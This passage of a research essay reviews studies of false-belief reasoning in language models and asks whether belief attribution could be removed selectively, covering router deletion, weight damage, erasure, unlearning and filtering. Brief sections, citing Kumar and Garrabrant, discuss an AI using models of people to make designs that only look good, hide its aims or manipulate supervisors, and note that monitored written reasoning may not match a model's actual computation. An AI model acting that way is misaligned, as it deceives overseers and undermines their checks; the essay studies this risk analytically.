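The first location is correct in the left column and wrong in the right. What the character saw changed the model's choices by 18 percentage points in the first row and 8 in the second. Using "thinks" had a larger effect, changing them by 38 points in the left column and 28 in the right.

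These averages include early versions of the model that had learned little, but the problem persisted through training. Late in pretraining, accuracy suddenly rose on passages without "thinks" in which the character missed the move, while it fell on passages with "thinks" in which the character saw it. A general shift towards the first location would produce both changes, even if the model had become no better at tracking who saw what. Later training to follow instructions improved accuracy on the first kind of passage but not the second.

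Rivière and colleagues also changed the name in the last sentence from David to Marta. Marta moved the wine herself, so the fridge is always the right answer. When the sentence read "Marta thinks", OLMo 2 13B favoured the garage. It was also more likely to favour the garage if David had missed the move, although that has no bearing on what Marta knows. In their statistical analysis, "thinks" changed the odds by a factor of about nine, and David's absence by a factor of about two and a half. The model seems to have detected that someone in the story was mistaken, but not to have reliably linked the mistake to the right person.

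The altered passages are odd because David comes home wanting the wine and the text then switches to what Marta thinks. A human reader might suspect that someone had moved the wine again. The study did not ask people the question about Marta, so it is unclear how much of the error is specific to language models.

The model also tended to name Marta when asked who had put the wine in the garage, although it could often report David's belief that the wine was there. Rewording the questions did not help. The passage implies that David knew where the wine was because he had put it there, so a model with a coherent record of events should have both facts, even though the witness rule strictly requires only that he knew.

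### What language statistics explain

In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) gave the same 192 passages to 41 open models from five families. What the character saw had a statistically reliable effect on 14 of the models. The best models were right on 74.5% of passages and the average model on 56.4%, compared with 82.7% for people. A model with ten times as many parameters was about eight percentage points more accurate on average. In an additional test, all seven larger models responded to what the character saw, but none scored above 73.4%.

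The researchers then tested whether the models' probabilities could account for the answers of 613 people. For every model, adding whether the character saw the move improved the predictions of people's answers. The best model's probabilities explained 26% of the variation in people's answers between passages. The language patterns these models learned therefore reproduce only part of how people respond to what a character knows.

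The models reproduce the effect of "thinks" much better. People also chose the first location more often when the sentence contained "thinks", and the effect was near the middle of the range for the models. One explanation is that a speaker who knows something is true would usually say "David knows", so "David thinks" suggests he may be wrong. A model could learn this association from how people use the words. An effect of "thinks" is therefore not a sign that a model lacks belief attribution. Unlike people, OLMo 2 13B is often influenced more by the word than by the events of the story.

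Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 17 open models. Larger models did better when the character missed the move but worse when the character saw it. This counts against the special-case claim, because better fact tracking should help most in the second case, where the believed location is the actual one. The word "thinks" improved accuracy when the character missed the move and lowered it when the character saw it. Instruction training weakened this effect, while further training for reasoning strengthened it. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also isolated a direction for "think" in the activations and found, by steering models along it, that it drove this behaviour.

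They found no sign of the passages in OLMo 2's training data, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain its results. But all three studies use the same 12 scenarios and some of the same models, so they are not independent replications. None of the studies includes the strongest systems. Yi and colleagues note that frontier models now often pass short Sally-Anne stories but remain below human level on harder tests.

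### Which step fails

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions to Beliefs*, tested separately whether models can work out what a character perceives and what the character therefore believes. They asked eight models to list who perceived each sentence of a story or conversation. Average accuracy was 78.1% on stories from the ToMi benchmark and 92.6% on conversations from FANToM. The prompt for the stories explained that characters perceive everything in their own location and nothing elsewhere, so the models didn't have to work out this rule themselves.

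The researchers then gave models the correct lists and asked about a character's beliefs. In a third condition, they removed every sentence describing something the character had not perceived. The table shows accuracy on ToMi's false-belief questions.

| Model | Story only | Correct list of who perceived what | Only what the character perceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.0% | 72.3% | 99.3% |
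| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 86.3% | 99.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 27.7% | 38.4% | 98.7% |
| Llama-3 70B | 80.3% | 32.0% | 98.0% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 59.7% | 60.7% | 97.0% |

Telling the models who had perceived each sentence helped little and sometimes made their answers worse, but removing the sentences the character had not perceived made them almost always right. Jung and colleagues conclude that the models could not suppress information that the character lacked. This fits the idea that belief attribution is fact tracking with an extra step, and that the models fail at the extra step.

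However, format complicates the comparison, because the printed examples show the list as computer-readable data and the filtered story as ordinary sentences. Llama-3's drop from 80.3% to 32.0% suggests that the format itself may have hurt its performance.

A missing step also doesn't explain the results for well-informed characters. When no character had missed anything important, GPT-4o answered only 66.0% of the filtered stories correctly. SymbolicToM, which turns questions about beliefs into questions about facts, got 100% with the same model. Jung and colleagues suspect that this rewording made the difference. If so, the model could find the object, but mentioning a character changed its answer.

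Some mistakes about beliefs clearly begin as mistakes about the world. Keller and Eisenmann discuss a story in which a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", which normally leads a character to expect chocolate. Tomer Ullman changed stories like this so that the character would no longer be mistaken, and GPT-3.5 often failed to adjust its answer. Researchers reviewed by Keller and Eisenmann found that many such errors came from misunderstanding the situation, such as failing to work out what someone can see through a transparent bag. Telling the model what the situation implied removed many of the errors.

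In Yi and colleagues' experiment, fact tracking appears to account for even more of the difficulty. With an external record of events, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 88.3% on one benchmark of household scenes and from 41.8% to 88.8% on another, compared with 82.5% and 93.5% for people. But the program that kept the record also noted what each character had seen and heard, so it did part of the belief attribution. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the remaining errors and found that the record was wrong or incomplete in 13 and correct in 27. In one of the 27, the model concluded that a character had been looking for chips, although she had seen some in a microwave and left them there. A better record of the facts would not fix this mistake about her goal.

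Researchers also classify errors differently. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), a study of reasoning models, counts it as a "state tracking error" when a model updates a character's belief after an event the character didn't witness. Jung and colleagues would count the same mistake as a failure to infer belief from perception. The share of belief errors attributed to poor state tracking therefore depends partly on how a study defines a state tracking error.

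### Whether training transfers

*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ExploreToM, a program that generates stories while recording the facts and each character's beliefs. It searches for stories that are difficult for a particular model. The paper treats a question about a character's beliefs as a test of state tracking alone if the answer would be the same for any character.

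| Model | Answer depends on the character | Same answer for every character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49% | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 37% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 45% | 26% |

Sclar and colleagues conclude that poor state tracking contributes to poor belief attribution. This strongly supports the special-case claim if the second column measures state tracking. But the questions in that column still mention a character, for example by asking where Anne will search for an apple or whether she believes it is salted. A model biased toward treating characters as mistaken could answer them incorrectly even if it tracks the facts, as OLMo 2 13B seems to do with Marta. Selecting difficult stories could also increase such errors. Questions about the same facts that don't mention a character would show whether the errors came from poor state tracking or from the mention of a character.

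Training on ExploreToM's stories raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on two other belief benchmarks, from 68% to 95% on ToMi and from 30% to 59% on Hi-ToM, which includes beliefs about beliefs. It did not help on a third, FANToM, which uses long conversations and on which the model scored below 1% before and after training.

The researchers trained five versions of the model on different mixtures of stories. The model scored high on ToMi only when a large share of the stories had at least one question whose answer depended on the character. Practice at tracking facts that every character agreed on was not enough. This result fits better with belief attribution requiring an extra step than with it being only fact tracking, because a model can answer every question about stories in which the characters agree without learning to leave out facts that a character doesn't know.

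The experiment provides little evidence about whether training on beliefs improves fact tracking. The model scored 96% on a dialogue state-tracking test both before and after training, so it had little room to improve.

Stories that require the extra step may also be uncommon unless someone writes them deliberately. When Sclar and colleagues generated random stories about people entering rooms, leaving them and moving objects, only 13% to 32% contained any question whose answer depended on the character. Only 5% to 9% of all questions had answers that differed from the facts. Human authors often write about misunderstandings, so these figures don't apply directly to ordinary text, but they fit the earlier estimate that belief tracking improves prediction only slightly.

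### A missing step or a set of cues

These results have two plausible explanations. A model might have one ability to track facts, plus an extra step for attributing beliefs that often fails. Or it might have learned overlapping cues, such as a character leaving the room or the word "thinks", that make the object's first location a more likely answer without any consistent record of who knows what.

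Jung and colleagues' filtering results and Pythia 12B's reliance on the actual location favour the first account. The errors about Marta and about characters who watched the move favour the second, as does the decline in larger models' accuracy when the character sees everything. The second account is more convincing for OLMo 2 13B on these passages, but it can't be the whole explanation, because what the character saw still affected the model's answers when the last sentence was the same.

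A third possibility is that the model can leave out events but doesn't reliably do so for the right character. This would explain why David's absence affected answers about Marta. The three models that Prakash and colleagues studied might have a similar weakness, because none could consistently answer questions involving visibility once a story had three characters. If so, a model might gradually learn during training to leave out events for the right character, and partway through that process it would look much like a model that relies on a collection of cues.

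### Stated beliefs and Pythia

The distinction between stated and derived beliefs may explain another apparent contradiction. Pythia-1B has an attention head that matters for questions about a stated belief, such as James's belief that the World Cup final is in Los Angeles. Yet in Rivière and colleagues' study, the model's average accuracy was between 46% and 58% for every combination of wording and knowledge. James's belief is in the prompt, so the model only has to retrieve it. The wine passage doesn't state David's belief, so the model has to derive it from what he saw. A model could have components for retrieving stated beliefs but none for deriving unstated ones.

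Poor fact tracking is a less likely explanation, because a Pythia model less than half the size did as well as people on the stories about tidying a room. Another possibility is that the head only favours words from the prompt. That would be enough to answer the question about James, but not to choose between the two locations in the passage about the wine, since both are in the text. The contradiction would then disappear even if the head had nothing to do with belief.

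Adding the sentence "David believes the wine is in the garage" to the passage would help distinguish these explanations. If Pythia-1B then answered correctly, and also did so when the sentence named the fridge instead, it could select a stated belief from two locations in the text but not derive one. If it still performed at chance, the head would probably be doing something simpler than selecting what someone believes.

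## Whether belief attribution can be removed without wider damage

Pythia 12B follows moved objects better than people do but takes almost no account of what a character saw, so a model can track objects well with little ability to attribute beliefs. That doesn't settle whether a developer could take a more capable model, which has both abilities, and remove only belief attribution. Premise 5 implies that the developer would fail, because nobody can selectively remove components that general competence also uses.

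### Systems that do not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant urge AI safety researchers to put more effort into systems that don't model people. They define a human model as any learned model of what people want, approve of, think or do. Two of their reasons for caution bear on belief attribution.

One reason to remove belief attribution is that it could make a system's work easier to check. Suppose engineers ask a powerful AI system to design a city's transit network, and they inspect the design before building it. If the system knows nothing about people, it cannot aim to impress the engineers, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it has learned what engineers approve of, it may find a design that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. A high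 mark is then weaker evidence that the student knows the subject.

A system with a good psychological model of people can predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. If a bug gives the system the wrong goal, those predictions help it hide what it is doing or manipulate the people in charge.

Manipulation depends on belief attribution more directly than the exam problem does. Deceiving someone means causing them to believe something false, and planning to do so requires predicting what they will see and conclude. But a system could learn which designs engineers approve of from a record of past approvals, without representing what any engineer believes. Removing belief attribution would therefore address only part of Kumar and Garrabrant's concern.

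They also explain why avoiding human models is difficult. It is unclear how to get much good out of a system that can prove theorems but has no information about what people want. Even describing a task like designing a transit network involves describing the people it is for, and abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Supervisors who correct how a system reasons, and not just its results, also give it information about themselves, so a developer who wants to avoid human models may have to give up a useful kind of oversight. However, supervisors may find it easier to check that a system is thinking only about physics than to check that it is thinking about people for the right reasons.

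Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments decisive, but they think developers should decide early whether a system will model people. In their view, human modelling is worth doing either very well or not at all. Removing belief attribution from a finished language model would be a late attempt to reverse that decision.

### What would count as removal

Selective removal of belief attribution means changing a model so that its performance falls a lot on belief tasks and little, if at all, on entity tracking, language and reasoning. The pattern of errors matters as much as the size of the fall. In the Sally-Anne story, where Anne moves the ball from the basket to the box, the answers should change as follows:

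| Question | Before | After selective removal | After general damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Sally look, if she missed the move? | basket | box | basket or box |
| Where will Sally look, if she saw the move? | box | box | basket or box |
| Where is the ball? | box | box | basket or box |

A model that had lost only belief attribution would answer every question about where Sally thinks the ball is with the ball's actual location. Its accuracy on these questions would fall to nearly zero in false-belief stories, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two places, but its other answers would stay correct. If accuracy falls to about 50% on all three questions, the model has probably lost track of the story.

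Removing an ability is also different from stopping a model from showing it. A model trained to decline every question about what someone thinks would fail every belief test, but it might still infer a reader's beliefs and use them to write a persuasive letter.

Sometimes a model fails to show an ability that nobody has tried to suppress. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, without instruction training, texts in which Ben thinks that a cup is blue and Anna knows that it is red, and had it complete what Anna thinks Ben thinks. The model was right 9% of the time, and worked examples raised this only to 11%. It was always right when the prompt led it through the reasoning, and almost always right when a shorter prompt had it state Ben's belief and then Anna's view of that belief. A researcher who had tried only the original prompt and the worked examples would have concluded that the model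 lacked the ability. Anyone who claims to have removed belief attribution should therefore try hard to restore it with examples, step-by-step prompts and some retraining.

### The sparse-parameter study

Wu and colleagues came closest to a deliberate removal when they overwrote the weights to which false-belief tasks are most sensitive. They estimated the sensitivity of each weight θ as the average of

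(∂ℓ/∂θ)²

over a set of belief stories, where ℓ is the model's loss on the last token. A weight scores high if a small change to it would alter the answer a lot. In each weight matrix they selected the most sensitive fraction, apart from the weights that matter most for ordinary web text. They tried 25 fractions, up to 50 weights per million, and reported the one that did most harm to each model's belief score. Picking the worst of 25 results makes the falls look somewhat larger than a fraction chosen in advance would have done.

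The average score fell from 57% to 46% across the 14 models that use the most common method of encoding token positions. Overwriting the same number of randomly chosen weights had almost no effect.

However, the score covers eight kinds of story, and the character is mistaken in only two of them. In the other six, the character knows the truth, for example because someone has told him about the move. Averaging Wu and colleagues' published scores separately for the two groups gives:

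| Type of story | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The character has a false belief | 41% | 32% |
| The character knows the truth | 63% | 50% |

Both scores fell by about a fifth of their starting value, whereas selective removal would have left the second unchanged. In Qwen2-7B, accuracy hardly changed on the two kinds of false-belief story but fell from 75% to 40% on stories in which the character could see inside the container. Average accuracy also fell from 59% to 50% on stories in which nobody moves the object, even though these require neither belief attribution nor tracking of changes.

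The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, by more than a loss of belief attribution could explain. Wu and colleagues describe the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as marginal. For Llama-3-8B, it rose from 6.14 to 7.46, an extra 0.28 bits per token. In the earlier illustration, losing the ability to track false beliefs would add at most about 0.000025 bits per token. Even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, it would explain less than a tenth of the increase.

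The lower scores on copying text and on the multiple-choice exam MMLU support the same conclusion. Copying scores fell most on longer passages. Exam scores fell more on questions about logical fallacies and moral scenarios than on global facts and school mathematics, where some scores rose. Wu and colleagues suggest that the subjects with larger falls are closer to theory of mind, but those subjects may simply require more careful reading.

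### Why the damage spread

The explanation lies in rotary position embedding, which these models use to encode word order. It rotates each query and key vector by an angle that depends on the token's position, so how well a query matches a key depends partly on how far apart the two tokens are. The sensitive weights were concentrated in the parts of the query and key vectors that are most active under this scheme.

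Overwriting them disturbed the attention sink. Many attention heads put most of their attention on the first token when nothing else is a good match, which keeps irrelevant words from affecting the result. This works because queries are nearly perpendicular to most keys but form a smaller angle with the first token's key. After the change, that angle grew from 66.5 to 69.2 degrees on average, and in one layer more than 30% of the sinks shifted. Attention then went to the wrong places. For example, one head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began to attend to commas.

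Wu and colleagues also tested Jamba-1.5-Mini, which doesn't use rotary embedding. Damaging its weights didn't lower the belief score at any fraction tested, and at the fraction they report the score rose from 61.8% to 63.4%. Jamba's original score was typical of the models tested, so a model can answer these questions without depending on weights of this kind. This is only one model, but the result fits the view that the experiment damaged a way of encoding position that belief tasks happen to need.

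The study therefore gives little support to premise 5. It damaged a mechanism that almost any reading task needs, and a more selective intervention might leave that mechanism intact. The search looked for the weights with the largest effect on a score, and weights that serve many purposes will rank high in such a search whatever the task. Excluding the weights most important for web text was meant to prevent this, but it may have failed because ordinary text rarely requires tracking who did what, and in what order, as exactly as a short puzzle does.

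Random weights are also a weak comparison, because most weights have little effect on any task. A more informative control would overwrite the weights most sensitive for an equally difficult task without characters, such as the boxes task. If belief scores fell just as far, the weights selected for belief would have no special connection with it.

### Deleting a router

Steele and colleagues made a much narrower cut. They had already found a few directions, the belief router, that make a model read out what a character believes instead of what is true. They then ran the model normally and deleted those directions from the vector at the end of the question. In symbols, deleting a set of directions replaces the vector r with

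r′ = r − VVᵀr

where the columns of V are perpendicular directions of length one. Everything in r that lies along those directions disappears, and the rest stays as it was. They did the same with the reality router for questions about what was true.

| Model | Question | Right before | Right after deleting the matching router |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Belief | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | Reality | 100% | 2.2% |
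| Qwen2.5-7B | Belief | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reality | 77% | 2% |

The texts contained two colours, one believed and one real. If the model had lost track of the colours, it would have been right about half the time by guessing between these two, or a quarter of the time by guessing among all four colours in the study. Instead, its answers shifted towards the wrong one of the two, so a question about Anna's belief tended to produce the real colour. Selectively removing belief attribution would have the same effect on the question about Sally when she missed the move.

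Steele and colleagues ran two controls, deleting eight random directions in one and what they call the "cross-position" router in the other. Neither made a noticeable difference, and in OLMo-2 the effects were below one percentage point. The cross-position router seems most likely to be the one for the other kind of question. If so, deleting the belief router also left answers about reality intact, which is plausible because the two routers are close to perpendicular.

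It is unknown whether the deletion damages other abilities, because Steele and colleagues report no test of wider abilities afterwards, such as predicting ordinary text, following objects between boxes or answering exam questions. Their purpose was to confirm that the models normally use the routers. A full test of selective removal would measure all of these abilities and include false-belief stories in which the model has to derive the belief.

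The experiment also deleted the router at only one token of one kind of question. A model writing a novel has to take account of what characters believe at many points, in dialogue and action as well as after the words "Anna thinks". To prevent this, a developer might have to delete the router at every token, which could do harm that the experiment could not have detected.

The deletion also didn't remove the information. The colour words come before the question, so changing the vector at the end of the question can't alter them, and a probe can tell from them which colour is believed and which is real. In terms of the earlier distinction, the deletion is closer to stopping expression than to removing the ability, although it acts inside the model and produces wrong answers instead of refusals. The information might still reach the output by another route. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the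 directions that controlled which colour the model reported had no effect on a conclusion it drew from that colour, so a model that can't report Anna's belief might still predict what she will do.

Even so, this is better evidence on premise 5 than the sparse-parameter study, and it supports the opposite conclusion. If the premise is right, any intervention strong enough to disable belief answers will also harm general competence. Here, removing a few directions reversed the belief answers, while removing eight random directions at the same point had almost no effect on the models.

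### What else would go with the router

The belief router may also handle contexts other than belief. In three smaller models, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* found that directions trained on one kind of context, such as a hypothetical, largely controlled answers about other kinds, including beliefs, paintings and the past. If the same is true of OLMo-2, deleting its belief router might also make it give a cup's real colour when asked what colour the cup is in a painting.

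The losses would extend beyond art. A customer-service model has to keep what a customer reports separate from what the courier recorded. Engineers ask what would happen if an open valve were closed, and accountants ask what a balance was last month. A model that answered all these questions with the present facts would pass the boxes task but be useless for much ordinary work. The removal would then spare the model's tracking of plain facts but damage its general competence.

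Some evidence from the same models suggests that the easiest separation to make is between how they handle reality and how they handle everything else. In all three models, the eight attention heads that did most to write the alternative context's colour into the output included none of the leading heads for the real colour. A developer could perhaps disable the heads for the alternative context and spare those for the real one, but the resulting model could discuss only what is actually the case.

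A developer may still be able to remove belief attribution more selectively. Transfer between contexts was incomplete, so part of the belief router may be specific to belief. Questions about what Alice used to believe and what she believes now also depended on separate directions. A developer could look for directions that control belief but don't affect how the model handles paintings, hypotheticals or the past, and delete only those.

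The first step would be to delete the belief router in OLMo-2-7B and then ask the model questions about paintings and hypotheticals. This would require little beyond the researchers' existing texts and methods. Until someone runs this test, transfer is only indirect evidence of what deletion would do. Directions that can switch an answer in some context may not be necessary for producing it, because the model could have a second way of selecting the same information.

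### Training models not to claim minds

Developers already train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious or have feelings, partly because such claims can reinforce some users' delusions. In people, attributing mental states to oneself is closely related to attributing them to others, so one might expect this training to weaken the chatbots' theory of mind.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, compared three instruction-trained models of 2 to 9 billion parameters with versions in which they had undone the effects of safety training. Scores on three theory-of-mind benchmarks did not differ significantly. The largest difference was on a benchmark of beliefs about beliefs, where the safety-trained models scored 4.2 percentage points higher (p = 0.063).

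The same group repeated the comparison in a follow-up. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, report how much mind the models attribute to various things on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Subject | With safety training | With its effects undone |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 |
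| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 |

All the differences except the one for humans were statistically significant. On two theory-of-mind benchmarks, the versions differed by only 1.4 and 0.2 percentage points, and neither difference was significant.

Belief attribution seems to have survived this training, which was meant to leave theory of mind alone. The questionnaire is about which things have minds, whereas a false-belief task is about what a particular person thinks. Someone who is sure that chatbots have no inner life can still say where Sally will look. The training only suppressed the tendency to claim consciousness, which came back when the researchers undid the training.

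The results still matter for planning a removal because the training affected more than its target. The safety-trained models rated animals well below people's average of 6.25, and they expressed less belief in God. A benchmark of reasoning ability would not have revealed either change. A developer who deleted a belief router and tested the model only on standard exams could miss similar side effects.

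In the follow-up, Kim and colleagues also say that all the models they looked at when they began the study did worse on theory of mind when claims of consciousness were suppressed, and that this changed with each new release. They call the improvement an engineering accomplishment. They give no figures, but the remark suggests that how cleanly developers can separate two abilities depends partly on training, and not only on how transformers work.

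### Erasure, unlearning and filtering

A developer could also try concept erasure, a more general method that changes a model's activations so that a probe can no longer read a chosen variable from them. Suppose the variable is where Sally thinks the ball is, and she is right in 90% of the stories used for the erasure. A probe that reads only the ball's actual location will then be right about her belief 90% of the time. To make her belief unreadable, the method would have to erase the actual location as well.

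With two possible locations, the developer could avoid this by using stories in which Sally is wrong exactly half the time, because the actual location then carries no information about her belief. The value slot would still be a problem, because if the model represents "basket" along the same directions whether it is the real location or the believed one, erasing those directions removes both. A better target would be whatever marks a value as Sally's, so the developer would have to consider the router again.

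Erasure can also give false reassurance, for the same reason that a failed probe can. A method could make Sally's believed location unreadable to a linear probe while the model still used a record of which events she saw.

Unlearning trains the model further, so that it gets worse at unwanted tasks and keeps its performance on others. A simple version lowers

L(retained) − λL(unwanted)

where L is the average loss on each set of texts and λ sets how much weight the unwanted set receives. If the unwanted set consists of false-belief stories and the retained set of stories in which everyone knows the facts, the model can satisfy this objective with a shortcut. It only has to give the object's real location whenever it sees the word "thinks". OLMo 2 13B already responds strongly to that word, so training might well find the shortcut. The model would then fail sentences such as "David thinks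 the wine is in the" and could still be right about where David goes to get the wine. The developer would need to test it on wordings and situations that the training didn't include.

A further test is to retrain the unlearned model on a few examples. If this restores the ability, the unlearning probably hid it rather than removed it. But models that have not undergone unlearning can also improve quickly, as Llama 3.1 8B did on ToMi after training on ExploreToM's stories. A fair test would therefore give the same examples to a comparable model that never had the ability and check whether the unlearned model improved faster.

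Filtering keeps certain texts out of the training data. It is attractive because the finished model has no hidden ability for retraining to uncover. The most drastic version comes from Kumar and Garrabrant, who suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on text and video made by people. But that would give up most of what makes language models useful.

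A filter that removed only stories about mistaken people would take out much less, but those stories would be hard to find. "Dave looks for the book in the" contains no word about the mind, while "we believe that the error is small" has nothing to do with false beliefs. The filter would have to work out what characters know, which is the ability the developer wants to keep out of the model. If it missed one in ten of the ten million relevant tokens in the earlier illustration, a million would remain. The model could also learn from fiction, hypotheticals and texts about the past to keep different versions of the facts apart, and later apply this to what characters believe.

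Pythia 12B has the combination of abilities that a filter would aim for, but it is a weak model by current standards. The larger OLMo 2 models, trained on far more text, began to take account of what characters saw. It is unclear whether filtering could preserve Pythia's combination of abilities in a model that was better in every other way.

### Rebuilding a belief in writing

All these methods act on a model's components or training data. The best reason to think that belief attribution would be hard to suppress concerns what a model can do with the abilities that are left. Suppose that a developer has cleanly removed whatever selects a character's belief, and that the model can still track facts and reason in writing. It could then answer the Sally-Anne question as follows:

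1. List the events in the story.
2. Note who is in the room for each one.
3. Copy out only the events for which Sally is in the room.
4. Using that list alone, say where the ball is.

None of these steps mentions what anyone thinks. The list contains only one location for the ball, so the model could answer the last question with the reality router alone, without choosing between a belief and a fact. SimToM raised GPT-4's scores with a similar procedure, although that model's ability to attribute beliefs was intact.

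To block this route, the developer would have to prevent the model from tracking who is where, from using its own notes or from answering questions about a short text. Any of these would severely reduce the model's general competence. The argument therefore supports the conclusion that belief attribution is hard to suppress on its own, even without premise 4 or premise 5. Even if the model has a separate component for belief and the developer removes it without side effects, the ability may come back in another form.

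No experiment has tested this directly. The nearest evidence is Steele and colleagues' work on nested beliefs, where two models without instruction training answered mostly wrong without written steps and made almost no errors with them. Those models still had all their components, and the steps referred to beliefs. The result shows that writing can bring out an ability that a model doesn't use unprompted, but not that it can replace a missing component. Deleting the belief router in OLMo-2-7B and then having the model work through the four steps could test that.

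The argument also assumes that something prompts the model to leave events out. A user could give it the procedure. Without such a procedure, a model with no notion of belief would have little reason to ignore the fact that the ball is in the box. But it might need only the rule that people look for things where they last encountered them. Butterfill and Apperly call this registration, and a model could learn it simply as a regularity in how people behave. Training that rewards correct predictions of behaviour would favour any written procedure that uses it.

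A rebuilt belief would be less reliable than one the model works out internally, and it would take more work to produce. The models tested on OmniToM often misjudged who had access to a piece of information, and an error of that kind at step 2 affects every later step. A story with five characters and 40 events requires 200 judgements about who witnessed what. Beliefs about other characters' beliefs require 20 lists, one for each ordered pair of characters, and so 800 judgements. Belief attribution would therefore be slower and require more computation, but it would still be feasible.

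Supervisors could also inspect the written steps. If a model could work out what its supervisors know only by listing what they had seen, they could search its reasoning for such lists. This would address some of Kumar and Garrabrant's concerns about manipulation, even though the model could still attribute beliefs. The search would work only if the model depended on what it wrote, and *One mechanism for many mental spaces* cites earlier evidence that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the computation that produced its answer.
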